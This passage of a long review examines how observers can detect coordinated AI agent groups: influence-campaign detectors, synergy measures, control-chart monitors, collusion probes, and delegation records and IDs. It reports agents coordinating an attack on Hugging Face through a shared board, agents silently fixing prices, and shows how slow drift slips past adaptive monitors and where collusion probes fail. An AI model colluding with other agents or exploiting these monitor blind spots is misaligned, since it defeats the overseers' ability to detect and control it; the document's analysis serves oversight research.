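| Similarity of original posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Positive tone of comments | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.65 |
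| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates can produce nearly as much coordination as planning together. Their results support this more strongly for whom the agents interacted with than for what they posted. The agents' interactions were slightly denser and more reciprocal without the planning meetings. But knowing their teammates produced only about three eighths of the total rise in the overlap of re-shared posts, and a fifth of the rise in the similarity of original posts. In a single larger run with 500 agents, including 100 operators, it produced a third of the rise in re-share overlap.

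The agents given a list of names were also ordered to coordinate. According to the paper, the conditions differed only in the information available, and no agent received explicit guidelines for coordinating. But the published prompt for the second condition, which was also used in the third, includes the instructions that agents "must actively coordinate" with their teammates and that coordination "is not optional". The results therefore show that a list of names and an order to coordinate can together achieve much of what meetings do, but not that the names alone would have been enough.

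The first condition is the most troublesome for an observer. Even operators that didn't know their teammates looked very different from ordinary users, and their re-shared posts overlapped more than twice as much. Some of this difference must come from their shared instructions, though operators could see and copy each other's public posts too. The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because half of the ordinary users opposed the campaign's views. A group of only genuine supporters would have been a fairer comparison.

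The agents' explanations provide more direct evidence of dependence. One agent wanted to re-share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it, but a platform's operators would see only the re-share. The simulation also had no moderators, used one model and promoted a single hashtag, so its figures are more useful for comparing the three conditions than for setting a threshold on a real platform.

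### Accounts from a campaign nobody has seen

Another approach is to check whether each account is an AI, without comparing it with others. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile, its pattern of posts and replies, and estimates of whether a language model wrote its text. The detector correctly classified 98.46% and 97.50% of accounts in two collections, one from Twitter and one from a simulation. If AI accounts are rare, error rates of about 1.5% and 2.5% could still mean that most flagged accounts are false alarms. Correctly identifying AI accounts also doesn't show which accounts are working together, because two AI accounts may belong to strangers and a campaign may include people.

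Detectors can also learn the habits of one operator rather than signs of manipulation in general. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested this on 20 Twitter campaigns. They used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Existing types of detector scored 0.84–0.92 on accounts from the state actor they were trained on, but 0.52–0.55 on accounts from another. The operators in this old data were not responding to the detectors, so the drop came from differences between the campaigns.

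Training on a wide range of simulated campaigns raised the score on unfamiliar actors from 0.62 to 0.81. The Klagenfurt researchers found a similar weakness in their detectors, which recognised the request patterns they were trained on far better than other patterns. High accuracy on known AI accounts is therefore weak evidence that a detector would recognise a new campaign.

### Movements that look like campaigns

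Members of genuine movements also act in sync. Thousands of people may share a petition within an hour because an organiser asked them to, or because the same news upset them all. With a good null model, most of those who reacted separately to the news should not be flagged as coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues mention a case in which adding ordinary accounts for comparison removed the statistical evidence that influence campaigns from different states were coordinating with each other.

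Activists who plan a day of action are a harder problem for these methods because they really are coordinating, so even a perfect test of dependence would flag them. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. Activists can coordinate under their own names, and a person with one fake account can deceive others without coordinating with anyone. According to the paper, researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones.

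Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for deception about who is behind the accounts, without judging whether the posts are true. This test would allow someone to openly use AI to translate their own opinions, but not to run accounts for 500 invented citizens, even if every post were accurate. The distinction is sensible, but posts rarely reveal who controls an account. Stronger identity checks would help, but they would burden people without identity documents and dissidents who need to remain anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms could verify users while letting them post anonymously.

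The identity test misses what Olejnik and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post AI-written messages that a central organiser has shaped. Every account belongs to the person it names, but readers may wrongly think that these people wrote their messages independently. Parties and charities have long given supporters suggested wording, so a ban on cyborg propaganda would cover many ordinary campaigns.

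Antonakaki and Ioannidis advise against using any of the detectors they tested without human review. Reviewers could recognise that a channel is repeating a news agency, and so remove some of the 32 false alarms in the earlier example. But they would struggle to distinguish a movement from a well-made imitation if they could see only the same posts as the detector. They would also need to know who created the accounts and how they behaved before the campaign, and the platform holds much of that information.

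Outside researchers often can't get the platform data they need to study these networks. Olejnik and colleagues report that platforms restrict access and that the data is fragmented, which makes campaigns across several sites especially hard to follow. Platforms also have a reason not to search too hard for fake accounts, since these can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore call for independent researchers to have access that protects users' privacy. They also call for platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to provide a way to correct mistakes.

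Better access would also improve the tests of detectors. Silva et al. and Iannucci et al. both relied on campaigns that platforms had already identified. Such lists are incomplete and favour the kinds of campaign that platforms can already catch. A detector could do well on them and still miss the campaigns that platforms miss.

### What a network is for

Even a confirmed network may have an unclear purpose. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran an influence operation on Twitter in 2016. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The operation may have failed to change votes, but its aims also included spreading uncertainty and distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout might not detect.

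A network's intended audience can be a clue to its purpose. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Analysts think its main audience is the programs that collect text for training language models. This would explain why the operators publish so much material for so few readers, although a badly run attempt to reach people could look similar. Evidence that the operators had tested whether AI models repeated their claims would strengthen this explanation.

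## Experiments that test whether a group of agents is more than its members

In an experiment, researchers can change one instruction and rerun a group of agents to see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real influence campaign. They decide what each agent knows, run the same kind of group hundreds of times and compare the results with those of agents that had no contact. This lets them look for structure that belongs to the group and not to any one member.

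### Information that only the pair contains

Suppose agent A posts a random bit, 0 or 1. Agent B sees it and has a hidden instruction to post either the same bit or the opposite. The experimenter picks B's instruction by tossing a coin, so the four possible pairs of bits are equally likely.

| B's hidden instruction | A's bit | B's bit | Sum of the two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0 | Even |
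| Copy | 1 | 1 | Even |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 1 | Odd |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | Odd |

Someone who sees only A's bit, or only B's, learns nothing about the instruction, because each bit is equally likely to be 0 under either instruction. But anyone who sees both bits can tell which instruction was given, because their sum is even exactly when B is copying.

*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits:

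$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is 0 when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and 1 bit when $X$ determines which of two equally likely values $Y$ takes. If $R$ is B's instruction, then $I(A;R) = 0$ and $I(B;R) = 0$, but $I(A,B;R) = 1$.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend splitting such a total into four parts. *Redundant* information is available from either agent, each agent may have some *unique* information, and *synergistic* information is available only from the two together:

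$$I(A,B;R) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_A + \text{Un}_B + \text{Syn}.$$

Since $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_A = I(A;R)$ and $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_B = I(B;R)$, there are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately. They commonly set the redundancy to the smaller of $I(A;R)$ and $I(B;R)$. In the example this is 0, so both unique parts are 0 and the whole bit is synergy. If each agent instead posted 1 for "copy" and 0 for "do the opposite", the whole bit would be redundant.

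If B always copied A, their bits would always match, and comparing them would reveal the link. With three agents, pairwise comparison can miss a fixed rule. Suppose the bits of A, B and C always have an even sum, and the four possible outcomes (000, 011, 101 and 110) are equally likely. Any two of the bits are independent, yet together they determine the third. Most detectors of coordinated accounts link accounts two at a time, so they would miss this rule.

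### A guessing game without communication

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds when the guesses add up to a hidden number. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they all receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

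Agents that all react in the same way can get stuck. If the hidden number is 55 and all ten guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all move up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high. To succeed, some have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and advised agents to try the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character with a name, a job and a personality. The theory-of-mind prompt kept the character and told the agent to think about what others might guess and to complement them.

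A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents, so Riedl used three smaller tests. The pair test measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses about both agents' next guesses. The triple test measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the best two of them. The group test compares the group's total error $V$ with the members' guesses $X_k$:

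$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

A positive $S$ means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

Positive scores on the pair and group tests don't establish coordination. Suppose two agents that never interact each pick a random bit and repeat it in the next round. Their total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The current total determines the next one, so it gives 1.5 bits of information about it, while each agent's own bit gives 0.5 bits. The group test therefore gives $1.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The pair test gives a full bit of synergy under either definition of redundancy that Riedl used. The scores are meaningful only when compared with those of agents that have the same habits but don't influence each other.

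Riedl compared the agents' guesses with several shuffled versions of them. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total but removes any lasting roles. Another reorders short blocks of rounds in the same way for all agents. This also disrupts each agent's own habits, so independent agents with stable habits could still score higher than the shuffled data. Riedl therefore removed steady trends from each agent's guesses and, in a stricter check, also removed what a simulated agent would have guessed by following the feedback mechanically.

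### What Riedl found

The main analysis sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. In that analysis, the pair test showed significant synergy under the plain and persona prompts, but only a marginal result under the theory-of-mind prompt ($p = 0.099$). With three categories, the result depended heavily on which comparison was used.

| Pair test with three categories | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
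|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends removed | $p = 0.0004$ | $p = 0.000003$ | $p = 0.991$ |
| Mechanical feedback-following removed | $p = 0.999$ | $p = 0.896$ | $p = 0.025$ |

Riedl relies on the stricter check and concludes that only the theory-of-mind groups had complementary structure that feedback alone doesn't explain. Riedl is right to prefer this check because it comes closest to removing the common cause. But the two rows show opposite results for every prompt, and $p = 0.025$ is modest evidence when it is the best of three results. Riedl and Rosas later describe the experiments as confirming emergence, which is too strong.

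One of the other robustness checks is also weaker than it sounds. Riedl repeated the pair test with the definition of redundancy given above, and calls it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But the equations rearrange to

$$\text{Syn} = I(A,B;R) - I(A;R) - I(B;R) + \text{Red},$$

so overestimating redundancy raises the estimate of synergy.

The evidence that the theory-of-mind groups were better aligned is much stronger. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error in these groups ($p \approx 10^{-14}$), but predicted almost nothing under the other two prompts. However, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than the best two did, so the agents mostly carried the same information. The theory-of-mind prompt seems to have made the group more predictable without making it harder to understand from its parts.

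These results also come from pooling many groups. On the group test, only about 3.5% of individual groups reached $p < 0.05$, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The pooled result was still highly significant under each prompt, which could happen if many groups showed an effect too small to establish in any one of them. An observer with only one group to study would usually have found no significant effect.

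The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better ($p = 0.014$). This makes sense for a task in which agents must aim for the same total with different guesses. Three other large models solved the task in 51–75% of games, while the small Llama 3.1 8B solved it in 5.5–14% and mostly swung between too high and too low. Agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning, because feedback such as "8 is too low, 9 is too high" seems contradictory when an agent doesn't account for the others changing their guesses too.

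The experiment also shows that the group looks coordinated only if an observer counts the feedback as part of the group rather than as shared context. Once the observer knows an agent's prompt, its past guesses and the feedback, the other agents' guesses don't help predict what it will do next, because nothing else reaches it. The feedback should count as part of the group because the agents' own guesses produce it, much as ants produce the pheromone that guides other ants.

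### Watching a whole system for change

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) addresses the simpler question of whether a system of agents has started to behave differently. It adapts the control chart, a tool manufacturers use to notice when a process drifts.

The monitor regularly sends every agent the same questions and turns the answers into embeddings. It then gives each agent, at each moment, a position on a map where agents that answer alike are close together. The map has far fewer dimensions than the embeddings, and in the experiments it had only one. The monitor measures how far the whole arrangement of agents has shifted between any two moments, and uses these distances to reduce the system's state at each moment to a single number. It raises an alarm when that number is too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period.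 A fixed chart always uses the same early period, while an adaptive chart uses the most recent rounds.

In the main simulation, five GPT-4o-mini agents with different stores of facts questioned each other. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The fixed chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. An adaptive chart that used the last 200 rounds rarely raised an alarm.

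The researchers then made one agent replace its answers with a set phrase, up to 75% of the time. The adaptive chart raised several alarms when this change was phased in over 10 rounds. The system stayed largely within the chart's limits when the change was spread over 800 rounds, although the other agents' accuracy fell more in the long run.

Suppose the monitored number normally has a standard deviation of 1, and the adaptive chart raises an alarm when the number is 3 away from its average over the previous 200 rounds. If the number rises by 0.01 per round, it will have risen by 8 after 800 rounds, but it will be only about 1 above that average, so the chart won't react.

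Helm and colleagues prove that adaptive charts of this kind can miss gradual changes, under assumptions that their simulations don't fully satisfy. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all honest learning and catch all slow manipulation. In larger simulations, which replaced the language models with simple rules, 100 faulty agents in one network of 100,000 passed their phrase to 57% of the others without raising the alarm rate.

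This method doesn't detect coordination. A single faulty agent or an update to the model that all the agents use could also set off the chart. Agents that have worked together from the start may never set it off, because nothing changes. The method also averages repeated answers from each agent, which can hide how the agents' answers relate to each other. In the parity example, A and B would each average 0.5 whether B copied A or did the opposite, so the chart wouldn't move when B's instruction changed. The chart also doesn't identify the agents responsible for a change, and the researchers didn't test adversaries that coordinate with each other.

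### How a group comes to share a false belief

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studies what happens when agents with partial information talk to each other. The game hides one of 28 national flags. Each agent sees a small piece, usually one sixteenth of the flag, and guesses the country before hearing from the others. The agents then share their guesses, so the researchers can separate what each agent already believed from what it picked up from others.

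In the main version, agents talk in random pairs and give a one-sentence reason for each guess. The results below are for groups of GPT-4o agents. Each range covers the results under different cut-offs for what counts as a consensus or a split. The remaining games ended with no clear pattern.

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
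| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

The average share of correct answers was highest with 16 agents. Small groups often agreed on the wrong country, while large ones tended to split between the right country and another plausible one.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a model in which some pieces of the flag clearly identify the true country, some point firmly to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with either kind of decisive piece keep their answer, while the others copy what they hear. In one example, about 29% of pieces point to the true country and 16% to the rival. A group of four then has a 25% chance of containing no agent with decisive evidence for the true country, and a 50% chance of containing none with decisive evidence for the rival. If the group has neither kind of agent, the belief that takes over depends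 largely on chance. If all the decisive pieces in the group point to the rival, the group adopts the false belief.

With 16 agents, those chances fall to about 0.4% and 6%, so both camps nearly always have firm supporters. Neither camp can convert the other's firm supporters, and the undecided agents hear from both. If the undecided agents copy either answer equally readily, they will on average split in the same ratio as the firm supporters, about 65 to 35 in a large group. Adding more agents doesn't remove the false belief, because it also adds agents whose evidence supports that belief.

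The model fits the broad pattern, but the researchers chose some of its settings to match the experiments. It reproduces the peak in accuracy only after they average over the evidence available in each game, and the peak then falls at 32 agents instead of 16.

How readily a belief spreads also depends on the model and the prompt. When enough messages contradicted it, Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned a correct answer that its own piece of the flag proved, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept the correct answer. When every agent could see all the guesses, telling agents to rely more on each other raised the share of correct answers from 54% to 81%. When agents interacted in random pairs, too much trust made the results worse.

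The researchers could also give one agent a more revealing piece and replay the game with the same schedule of conversations. In a game with eight agents, changing one agent's piece raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 100%. They had correctly predicted that this agent would matter most, by scoring each agent on how much the new piece would help it and how soon its messages could reach the others. The scores were less accurate for the other agents. An agent with a score of 1.01 added 13 percentage points, while one with a score of 0.47 added 50. Each of these figures comes from a single game. Over ten runs, changing one eighth of the pieces raised accuracy by 40 percentage points with 8 agents, but only about 17 with 128.

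Pavlova and Tanaka compare the game to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because agents in the game each see a different piece of the flag, while the OpenAI agents could all read the same paper. To measure how much the message board contributed, researchers would have to record the agents' beliefs before they read it, or rerun the agents without it.

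An observer also can't conclude from disagreement that agents haven't communicated. In the game's largest groups, agents talked at length but still ended up split more often than not.

### Evidence from activations and system logs

Whoever runs a model can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it produces text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting collusion this way. The detector uses a linear probe, which learns a direction $d$ separating the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. It gives agent $i$, with activations $\bar z_i$, the score

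$$s_i = \bar z_i \cdot d,$$

then combines the agents' scores and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold.

On the benchmark's core scenarios, which supply the training data, the method reached an AUC of 1.00. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reproduced this result with activations from Qwen3-32B. On unfamiliar types of scenario, the best method for each model reached only 0.79–0.85, which corresponds to catching 17–23% of collusion at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even this is optimistic, because each part of the test has at most 36 honest cases, too few to measure a rate of 1%. A detector with no false alarms in 36 cases could still have a true false-positive rate of about 8%.

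Probes also depend on collusion being detectable in individual agents' activations. That is plausible for agents that know they are colluding. But an agent that tidies a spreadsheet without knowing it is for a dossier may have the same activations as one doing ordinary office work.

ALTEDA, the log-based system mentioned earlier, looks for evidence outside the model. According to *SwarmReconGuard*, ALTEDA also uses logs synchronised across sources to attribute the threats it detects. Synchronised logs could help because they show the order of events on different machines, and one agent can't have relied on a file before another created it. *SwarmReconGuard* gives no accuracy figures for ALTEDA, so it doesn't show that the system works on unfamiliar agents or networks. Detectors that read only requests did badly on new patterns, and richer logs don't necessarily solve this.

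### Which tests could work on real traffic

| Test | What it requires | Use on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy measures | Many rounds of comparable actions, and something to predict | Possible with logs, but convincing results need many repeated groups |
| Control chart | Regular answers from the agents to set questions | Possible for a developer, but not for a website that only receives requests |
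| Activation probe | Access to the model's activations | Possible for whoever runs the model, but weak on new scenarios |
| Log attribution | Synchronised logs from several systems | Possible for an operator that controls those systems |
| Replacing one agent's evidence | The ability to replay the group | Needs controlled repeats |

Synergy is the hardest of these to measure outside the laboratory. Riedl knew which ten agents formed each group, but a monitor usually has to find the group first, and even 1,000 sessions contain about 166 million sets of three to test. Riedl could also simulate an agent that merely followed the feedback, because the game had simple rules, but nobody has an equally good model of what thousands of unrelated customers would normally do. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what to count as the parts, what outcome to predict or over what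 period, and each choice can change the result.

A developer that already suspects a particular group can do better by rerunning the same agents with the same prompts and tasks, but with the channel between them closed. If the pattern persists across enough repeats, a common cause is enough to explain it. If it disappears, the agents were probably relying on each other.

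## What agents and their operators declare about acting together

Agents that work together usually write to each other, and their operators often keep records of which agents they started. An observer with access to these messages or records can sometimes learn from them that a group exists, without a statistical test. Deciding how much to believe them is harder, because a message or record can be mistaken or false.

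### Offers, assignments and acceptances

On the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues counted 24,778 messages addressed to a particular agent. In some, the sender offered help and stated how much budget it had left. In others, the sender assigned a job, asked for a file or agreed to another agent's request.

An offer shows only that one agent is willing to cooperate. An assignment shows that one agent has asked another to do something, but the other may never read the request. An acceptance shows that the message arrived. The best evidence that agents are acting together is an acceptance followed by the promised act, as in the crash test described earlier, which one agent ran after another asked it to by name.

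Even then, an acceptance is much stronger evidence when the job is specific, because the agent is less likely to have done it without the message. If one agent in 200 would have tried to crash its own system anyway, and nearly every agent that accepted a request to do so would try, the likelihood ratio is close to 200. But at the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. If one of them accepted a general request to work on Hugging Face and then did so, the ratio would be at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.1.

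A lack of messages between agents is weak evidence that they are acting independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of three to eight agents competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

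### Who wrote a message

Names on the Hugging Face board did not prove who had written a message, so some agents started signing theirs on 13 July. Each agent created a pair of matching keys, published one beside its name and signed its posts with the other, which it kept secret. Anyone could then check a signature against the published key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages.

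A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever held the key, but not which session held it, because nobody had vouched for the name attached to the key when it first appeared. The agents also didn't always use the scheme properly. One noticed that a message appeared to have a signature, wondered whether to check it, and apparently acted on the message without checking.

A company can tie messages to sessions more firmly. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that accepts a user's message only with a code computed from the user's secret key. The code covers the user's identity, the session, the content, the time and a single-use number. The first valid message ties the session to that user, and each later tool call must name the message it serves. A claim in the message text that the owner has approved something gives the agent no extra authority. An investigator can trace an action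 back to an instruction, although the code doesn't show that the instruction was honest.

### "Collective" and "swarm"

What an agent calls the group is weaker evidence of acting together than its acceptance of an assignment. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that agents often used neutral terms such as "other agents" when they first discovered the board, while other excerpts mention a "collective" or a "swarm". This would fit the essay's suggestion, described earlier, that a group identity spread through the board's posts.

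Douglas and colleagues, whose research the essay cites, found that a model's sense of what it is could shift even after a conversation about something else, if the user held a particular theory of AI identity. Readers of the board's posts therefore wouldn't have needed an argument that they belonged to a swarm. A separate paper, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), found that larger models had less stable identities in conversation and tended to invent details about themselves. This supports the idea that self-descriptions are unstable, but doesn't show that agents come to share a group identity or that such an identity changes what they do.

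An agent may also use "swarm" just to describe what it sees. One agent described its surroundings by writing that the task environment "seems swarm". Another worried about exposing credentials to the swarm, which it was describing as an audience. Neither was clearly calling itself a member. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that used "swarm" when it first encountered the board and then considered joining a team. That agent could have picked up the word from the posts, but it had hardly had time to develop a new identity through long contact with the group.

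Copies of one model may also choose the same word independently. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a programming project at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of all possible pairs of agents therefore shared a name that an outsider might think distinctive enough to suggest contact. A reader of the essay suggests that the agents could have learned to associate themselves with swarms from public discussion of AI swarms in early 2026, which would mean the label had a common cause.

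The essay's hypothesis is still plausible, because an agent can describe a group accurately and then start to see itself as a member. But the label alone doesn't show that the agent belongs to the group or that its behaviour has changed.

### Records that link a task to its parts

An operator can show which sessions belong together by recording which agent started which. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that the operator has to record this while the agents are running, because logs of their actions may not be enough to reconstruct who delegated what. Suppose two orchestrators each start one worker, and both workers query the same database. The database's log may fit either pairing of workers and orchestrators.

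Adding a session or task number to each log entry doesn't fully solve this. Work that crosses several systems may get a separate session number in each, and an agent that fails and tries again can produce several sessions for one job. A simple number also can't show that a worker passed part of its job to another worker. The operator needs to store a link each time one job creates another. The operator can then follow the links down from a task to find every session that worked on it, or up from a session to find where the work came from. In the staff dossier example, the links would lead from the session that tidied a spreadsheet back to the request for the dossier.

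*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the web standard W3C PROV already has a relation, "actedOnBehalfOf", for recording that one agent acted for another. But a job with dozens of tool calls, several sub-agents and thousands of documents produces a large graph that is hard to search quickly. *SARC* (2026) proposes recording, for each action, which agent chose it, which agent carried it out, and the whole chain of people and agents above it. Without the chain, a company could keep a log that looks complete but doesn't show who acted for whom.

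When the agents belong to different companies, each company also needs a reason to trust the others' entries. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a design in which each agent does the part of a task that it can and passes on the rest in a signed message. The message includes the task's identifier, the agent's result, the remaining work and a hash of the previous message. A hash is a short code that changes if somebody alters the text, so an agent in the middle of the chain can't secretly rewrite what came before. An investigator can use the chain to see who took part and, because it starts with the user's description of the task, what the user said the work was for.

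If only the sub-agent's operator signs a link, someone who steals that operator's key can claim that another company ordered the work. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three designs and finds that only the one that also requires the parent's signature rejects such a claim. Requiring both signatures protects innocent companies from being named as the orchestrator, but it can't reveal a link that both sides have agreed to leave out.

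### IDs that outsiders can check

These records help an outside service only if it can see part of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI, roughly a session, an ID that it presents to the services it uses. The ID would include a unique identifier and other information, such as safety documents, past incidents, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created.

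Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from these IDs to the original agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs may only save time.

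Existing credentials don't provide these links. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an OAuth token, which gives a program access to a particular service, can't connect an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. The paper also discusses tying an agent to a legally responsible person or company, whose name needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it when there is a good reason, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

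Providers can easily lose track of which instances are linked. If a user copies text by hand from one session into a new one, the provider may not know that the sessions are connected. A user can also run a program that combines the outputs of two sessions, and to the provider these would look like chats from two separate customers or unrelated chats from one. The 2024 paper suggests that a provider could look for similarities between one user's sessions, but describes this as invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high. Looking for similarities would again mean inferring membership from behaviour.

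### What each kind of declaration reveals

Most standards in use or under development were designed to identify a client or give it access, not to show which sessions share a task.

The main proposal for websites is Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its requests so that a site can check the signature against a registered public key. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), this authenticates the platform that runs the agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports that Cloudflare also has programmes for recognising registered bots and signed agents. But an ordinary script can use a valid agent identity, so a signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved.

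*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents also declare, with each request, which user they represent and what they intend to do. This would give a site more information, but if each of a hundred agents truthfully declared that it intended to look up three records, the site still wouldn't know what somebody planned to do with all 300.

*AI Identity* (2026) finds that standards bodies mostly treat agents as running software, not as users, both within and between companies. The SPIFFE standard gives each piece of software an identity within an organisation, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) handles contact between agents of different organisations. *RAILS* (2026) explains that A2A lets agents find each other, exchange descriptions of their abilities and hand on parts of a task. Work may pass through several agents this way, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible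 if the last one fails. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) calls the published information about an agent an "agent card". A card can show an observer what an agent can do, but not which job it is doing now.

The law can also require a declaration. Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, people must be told that they are interacting with an AI system. Chan and colleagues (2024) note that someone who knows this may still not know which system it is.

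| Declaration | Is the client an AI agent? | Who operates it? | Which sessions share a task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 50(1) | Reveals that it is an AI | Not necessarily | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Claimed, not proved | The platform | No |
| Proposed headers with user and intent | Claimed, not proved | The operator and the user represented | No |
| SPIFFE identity | Identifies software | The organisation | No |
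| A2A | Identifies agents to each other | Often | Partly, for work handed on through A2A |
| Instance ID with links | Yes, if the ID is genuine | The provider, and the user if included | Yes, where the links survive |
| Signed delegation record | Identifies the participants | Each party that signs | Yes, for recorded links |

Only the last two were designed to show which sessions share a task, and both are proposals. Checking Web Bot Auth signatures can show an outside service that 500 visitors came from one platform, but those visitors could still be acting for 500 unrelated customers.

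### Swarms that nobody hides

Many groups declare that they are working together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents received the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, checked each other's findings, built their own tools and learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 while processing 6.5 million. This comparison overstates the benefit of coordination, because the independent agents had to focus on the core of each project and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

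From its traffic alone, this group could look a lot like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Copies of a model used a shared board, divided up the work and looked for security flaws. The main difference is that Anthropic had chosen the task and knew the agents were working on it together.

Defra, the British government department for farming and the environment, built a much smaller example in early 2025. Its *Agent swarms* describes an orchestrator and three specialist agents that analysed policy documents. One commented on the writing, another looked for missing information and the third flagged vague language. The orchestrator chose which agent to call next, and all of them could read the whole conversation. A person had to approve the analysis or send it back, and the system limited the number of tool calls. A hostile group could divide the roles in the same way, so the important facts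 are that Defra disclosed the task and kept a person responsible for the result.

The number of agents is also a poor warning sign. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a famous mathematical problem, and that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had no evidence that the problem needed so many.

OpenAI says it intends to keep agents isolated in most training and evaluation runs, but in some it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. A message between two agents is therefore suspicious only if their runs didn't allow it. If each session's record stated whether communication was allowed, a monitor could flag unauthorised contact without understanding what the agents were discussing. That might have drawn attention to the improvised message boards well before the attack.

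Agents declared to be a team may also depend little on each other. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together and found that some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. An operator's statement that its agents form a team is good evidence that they share a task, but an observer still has to check whether they relied on each other.

### The groups that do not declare themselves

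People running scams have reasons not to declare their agents. Honest operators do have reasons to, and the usual argument is that their declarations still help because they leave fewer groups to examine.

In the earlier example of 10 swarms among 10,000 groups, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raised 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If 10 of 10,000 groups are hostile, and 90% of the innocent groups but none of the hostile ones make declarations that the monitor can verify, the monitor has to examine only 999 innocent groups and the 10 hostile ones. The same detector still raises 9 correct alarms but only about 10 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms are real.

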